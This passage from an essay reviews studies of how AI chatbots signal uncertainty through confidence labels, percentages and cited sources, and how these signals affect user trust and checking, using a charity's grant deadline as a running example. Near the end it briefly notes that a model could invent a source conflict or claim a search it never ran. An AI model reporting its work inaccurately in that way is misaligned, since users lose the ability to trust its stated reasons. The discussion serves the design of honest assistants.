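Participants trusted answers with confidence labels most, followed by answers with source labels. Both scored significantly higher than answers with percentages, which came last, but the margins were small (*d* = 0.13 and 0.16, where *d* is the difference in mean trust, measured in standard deviations). A randomly chosen person from the source-label group would report more trust than one from the percentage group about 54% of the time. Trust in answers with any of these indicators did not differ significantly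 from trust in answers with none.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between indicators disappeared. In the groups that had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

On average, trust fell more for answers marked high-confidence (0.57 points) than for those marked low-confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. This fits Vullioud and colleagues' finding that confident advisers lose more trust when their advice fails. But high-confidence answers also tended to get better ratings before the reveal, which left more room for those ratings to drop.

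### What users think "confidence" means

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who had different ideas of what a chatbot's confidence meant. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. Some took it to mean that the sources agreed, and others that the chatbot had already checked its answer. One said high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

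How users interpret a confidence figure affects whether they check the answer. Suppose an assistant gives the charity a grant deadline and says it is "85% confident". Acting on a wrong date would cost £100, and checking would cost £10. Someone who reads 85% as the chance that the date is right expects to lose £15 by not checking, so pays the £10 to check. Someone who thinks the assistant has already verified the date sees no reason to check. A third person may take 85% to mean that the date matches the agency's page, but still has to judge whether the page is current.

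Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although in the experiment participants trusted answers with percentages least. The lower trust may be appropriate, since half of the percentages were 30%, and a user should be wary of an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Many interviewees also said that a confidence figure was not enough without sources showing what it was based on.

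### "Not all the sources I checked agree"

Participants rated whether the chatbot gave them enough information to judge its accuracy. The combination of source icons and confidence wording scored highest, averaging 3.50 out of 5, but the difference was significant only against the confidence bubble (3.34). No group saw the wording without the icons, so the experiment can't show how much the wording contributed.

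The doubtful version of the labetalol answer contained the warning "not all the sources I checked agree on this information". This is both an attributional hedge and a confidence hedge, because it indicates that the chatbot consulted sources and gives their disagreement as the reason for doubt. With "I'm not sure", the user wouldn't know whether the chatbot had looked anything up. But the warning leaves out which sources disagree and what doses they give, so a patient can't tell whether the disagreement is between 100 mg and 120 mg or between 100 mg and 500 mg.

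The wording for the other questions was less useful. The doubtful physics answer warned of possible "disagreement in the math world", but nobody disputes the formula for the block's acceleration. The confident answer about the snake plant began with "Plant experts agree", without naming any. The condition therefore tested several kinds of phrase together, and better wording might have had a larger effect.

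The researchers wrote these phrases and assigned them at random, so the warning about disagreeing sources was as likely to appear with the right dose as with the wrong one. A real assistant could also claim a disagreement that doesn't exist, so its stated reasons for doubt need to match the sources, just as its citations do.

### Reasons for doubt drawn from the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons for doubt affect decisions. They gave 208 people eight claims to assess, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, and could open two documents containing the evidence.

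One group saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, based on where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim and with each other. A second group saw an argument for the verdict, and a third saw neither.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| Argument for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
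| Neither | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

People who saw reasons for the certainty used the fewest wrong verdicts, but the differences between groups were small and could be due to chance. Access to the documents may have made the explanations less important. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, a much higher rate than in most experiments with links. The documents opened inside the task, which made them easy to check.

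The reasons were also hard to follow. For the windmill claim, the model's explanation included a match between the words "expended to" in one document and "invested in building" in the claim. It was more useful to know that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, which was clearer in the argument for the verdict. One participant found some of the explanations for uncertainty "very contradictory and confused". A plain sentence about the conflict might have worked better.

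The percentages had a clearer effect. Participants used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. High-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right, because the researchers had balanced certainty across correct and incorrect verdicts. As in the experiment with screenshots, people responded to a confidence signal that couldn't help them judge whether an answer was right, but here it changed what they did as well as how they rated the answer.

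In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) put uncertainty estimates next to working links. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. They could open the model's links or search Google. One group saw no uncertainty estimates, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The last saw individual words shaded according to the model's token probabilities.

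| How uncertainty appeared | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram with scores | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed participants' accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often overall, perhaps because it left most of the text looking reliable. The researchers didn't select the estimates for quality, and they note that models are often overconfident when wrong, so the displays may have given participants little useful warning.

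The diagram made people check less. The estimated rate of clicking on links fell from 55.7% without uncertainty estimates to 31.8% with the diagram, and the rate of searching the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. One participant said the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". But in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, "I'm not sure, but" prompted more searches. A short expression of doubt shows users that the question is still open, while a detailed diagram may look as if someone has already weighed the evidence. The model had also written and scored the diagram's arguments itself, so reading them could not replace an independent check.

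The reason for doubt can also affect where users look next. *U-Lens* (2026) describes users who asked the model further questions when an answer was vague or used unfamiliar terms. When they were unsure about a longer passage, they rarely tried to verify every claim in it. One participant suggested that the model "could explain why it is uncertain". Asking the assistant again may be enough if the charity's doubt comes from an unclear term in the grant rules, but the charity needs to contact the agency if two official pages give different deadlines.

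### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Biswas and Lin note that earlier experiments seem to conflict, since access to sources could help users identify wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust in poorly supported ones. Kim and colleagues found both effects in one experiment, where links made wrong answers seem better justified, but participants accepted fewer of these answers. Li and Aral mainly measured ratings, so higher trust in their experiment doesn't imply more overreliance.

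How well trust ratings predict decisions depends on what people are rating. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers, 70% of which were right, with one of three kinds of supporting information. Those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), but trust in the supporting information was almost unrelated to acceptance (0.06). Researchers who asked only about trust in the sources might therefore have missed a change in behaviour that they would have found by asking about trust in the AI. Neither question would show whether the extra answers people accepted were right.

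*Show me the evidence* also reports a positive overall correlation between trust and use of the AI's verdicts (0.43), but negative correlations within each of the three explanation groups. Trust ratings did not differ measurably between the groups, so these results are hard to reconcile and may reflect a mistake in the analysis. The overall correlation is therefore weak evidence.

The experiments also differed in whether people could use the sources. Warren and colleagues showed static screenshots, so the source icons could make an answer look credible, but no one could open them to find out that 500 mg was the wrong dose. Participants also had no decision to make, so they had little reason to examine the answer closely.

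Participants in Li and Aral's experiment could open the links, but they only had to rate the answers and say whether they would share them. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer. They also clicked more, but the count included clicks on the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many links they opened.

The quality of the linked pages matters too. The links in Kim and colleagues' study led to mostly accurate pages, which made errors easier to catch. None of the studies that compared sources with stated confidence both varied the accuracy of the sources and counted how many wrong answers people adopted.

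Some of the trust that references added may have been deserved, since Li and Aral found factual errors in only two of their nine answers. To compare the two kinds of hedge properly, an experiment would need to vary sources and confidence wording separately, use both right and wrong answers, and let people open the sources before deciding. Some of the sources should contain errors, as they do in ordinary use.

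### The grant deadline in three situations

An assistant that writes "I'm not sure, but I think the deadline is 14 March" could be unsure for any of several reasons, and each calls for a different response from the charity. The rewritten answers below replace "I'm not sure" with the reason.

| Situation | What the assistant could write | What the charity can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict | The agency's call for applications gives 14 March (link), but its grants calendar gives 4 March (link). I can't tell which is right. | Work towards 4 March and ask the agency |
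| The source is old | Last year's deadline was 14 March, according to the agency's call for applications (link). I couldn't find this year's call. | Look for a new call or ask when it will appear |
| No source found | I couldn't find a page that gives the deadline. I recall 14 March but can't trace that date to a source. | Treat the date as a lead and contact the agency |

The answer for conflicting sources names the pages and gives both dates, which is more useful than saying "not all the sources I checked agree". The charity can see that the dates are ten days apart and work to the earlier one to be safe. If the assistant has grounds for preferring one date, it can add a confidence hedge with the reason, such as "14 March is probably right, because the agency updated the call last week", so that the charity can judge the reason for itself.

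In the second situation, word order matters. "The deadline is 14 March, but that call is last year's" starts with a claim the call doesn't support, and someone in a hurry may copy the date and miss the rest. Starting with "Last year's deadline" qualifies the date immediately, so the sentence is accurate even if the reader stops halfway. It also attributes only last year's deadline to the agency, which is all the call supports.

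When the assistant finds no source, it should say so, because users may otherwise assume that it has one. Łajewska and Balog tested notices that did this.

It is less clear whether the assistant should give a date it can't trace to a source at all. The date may help the charity search for the right page, but the charity may also remember 14 March and forget that the assistant couldn't trace it. For a casual question about when a shop closes, an uncertain time is probably better than none. If the charity would lose its grant by missing the deadline, the assistant could leave out the date and give the agency's contact details instead.

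These answers help only if they are true. "I couldn't find this year's call" suggests that the assistant looked for it, but a model can write the sentence without searching. It can also misread the date on a page or report a conflict between two pages that agree. Developers could reduce this risk by having software record which pages the assistant opened and copy the dates from them. The charity could then see that the assistant had opened last year's call and nothing newer.
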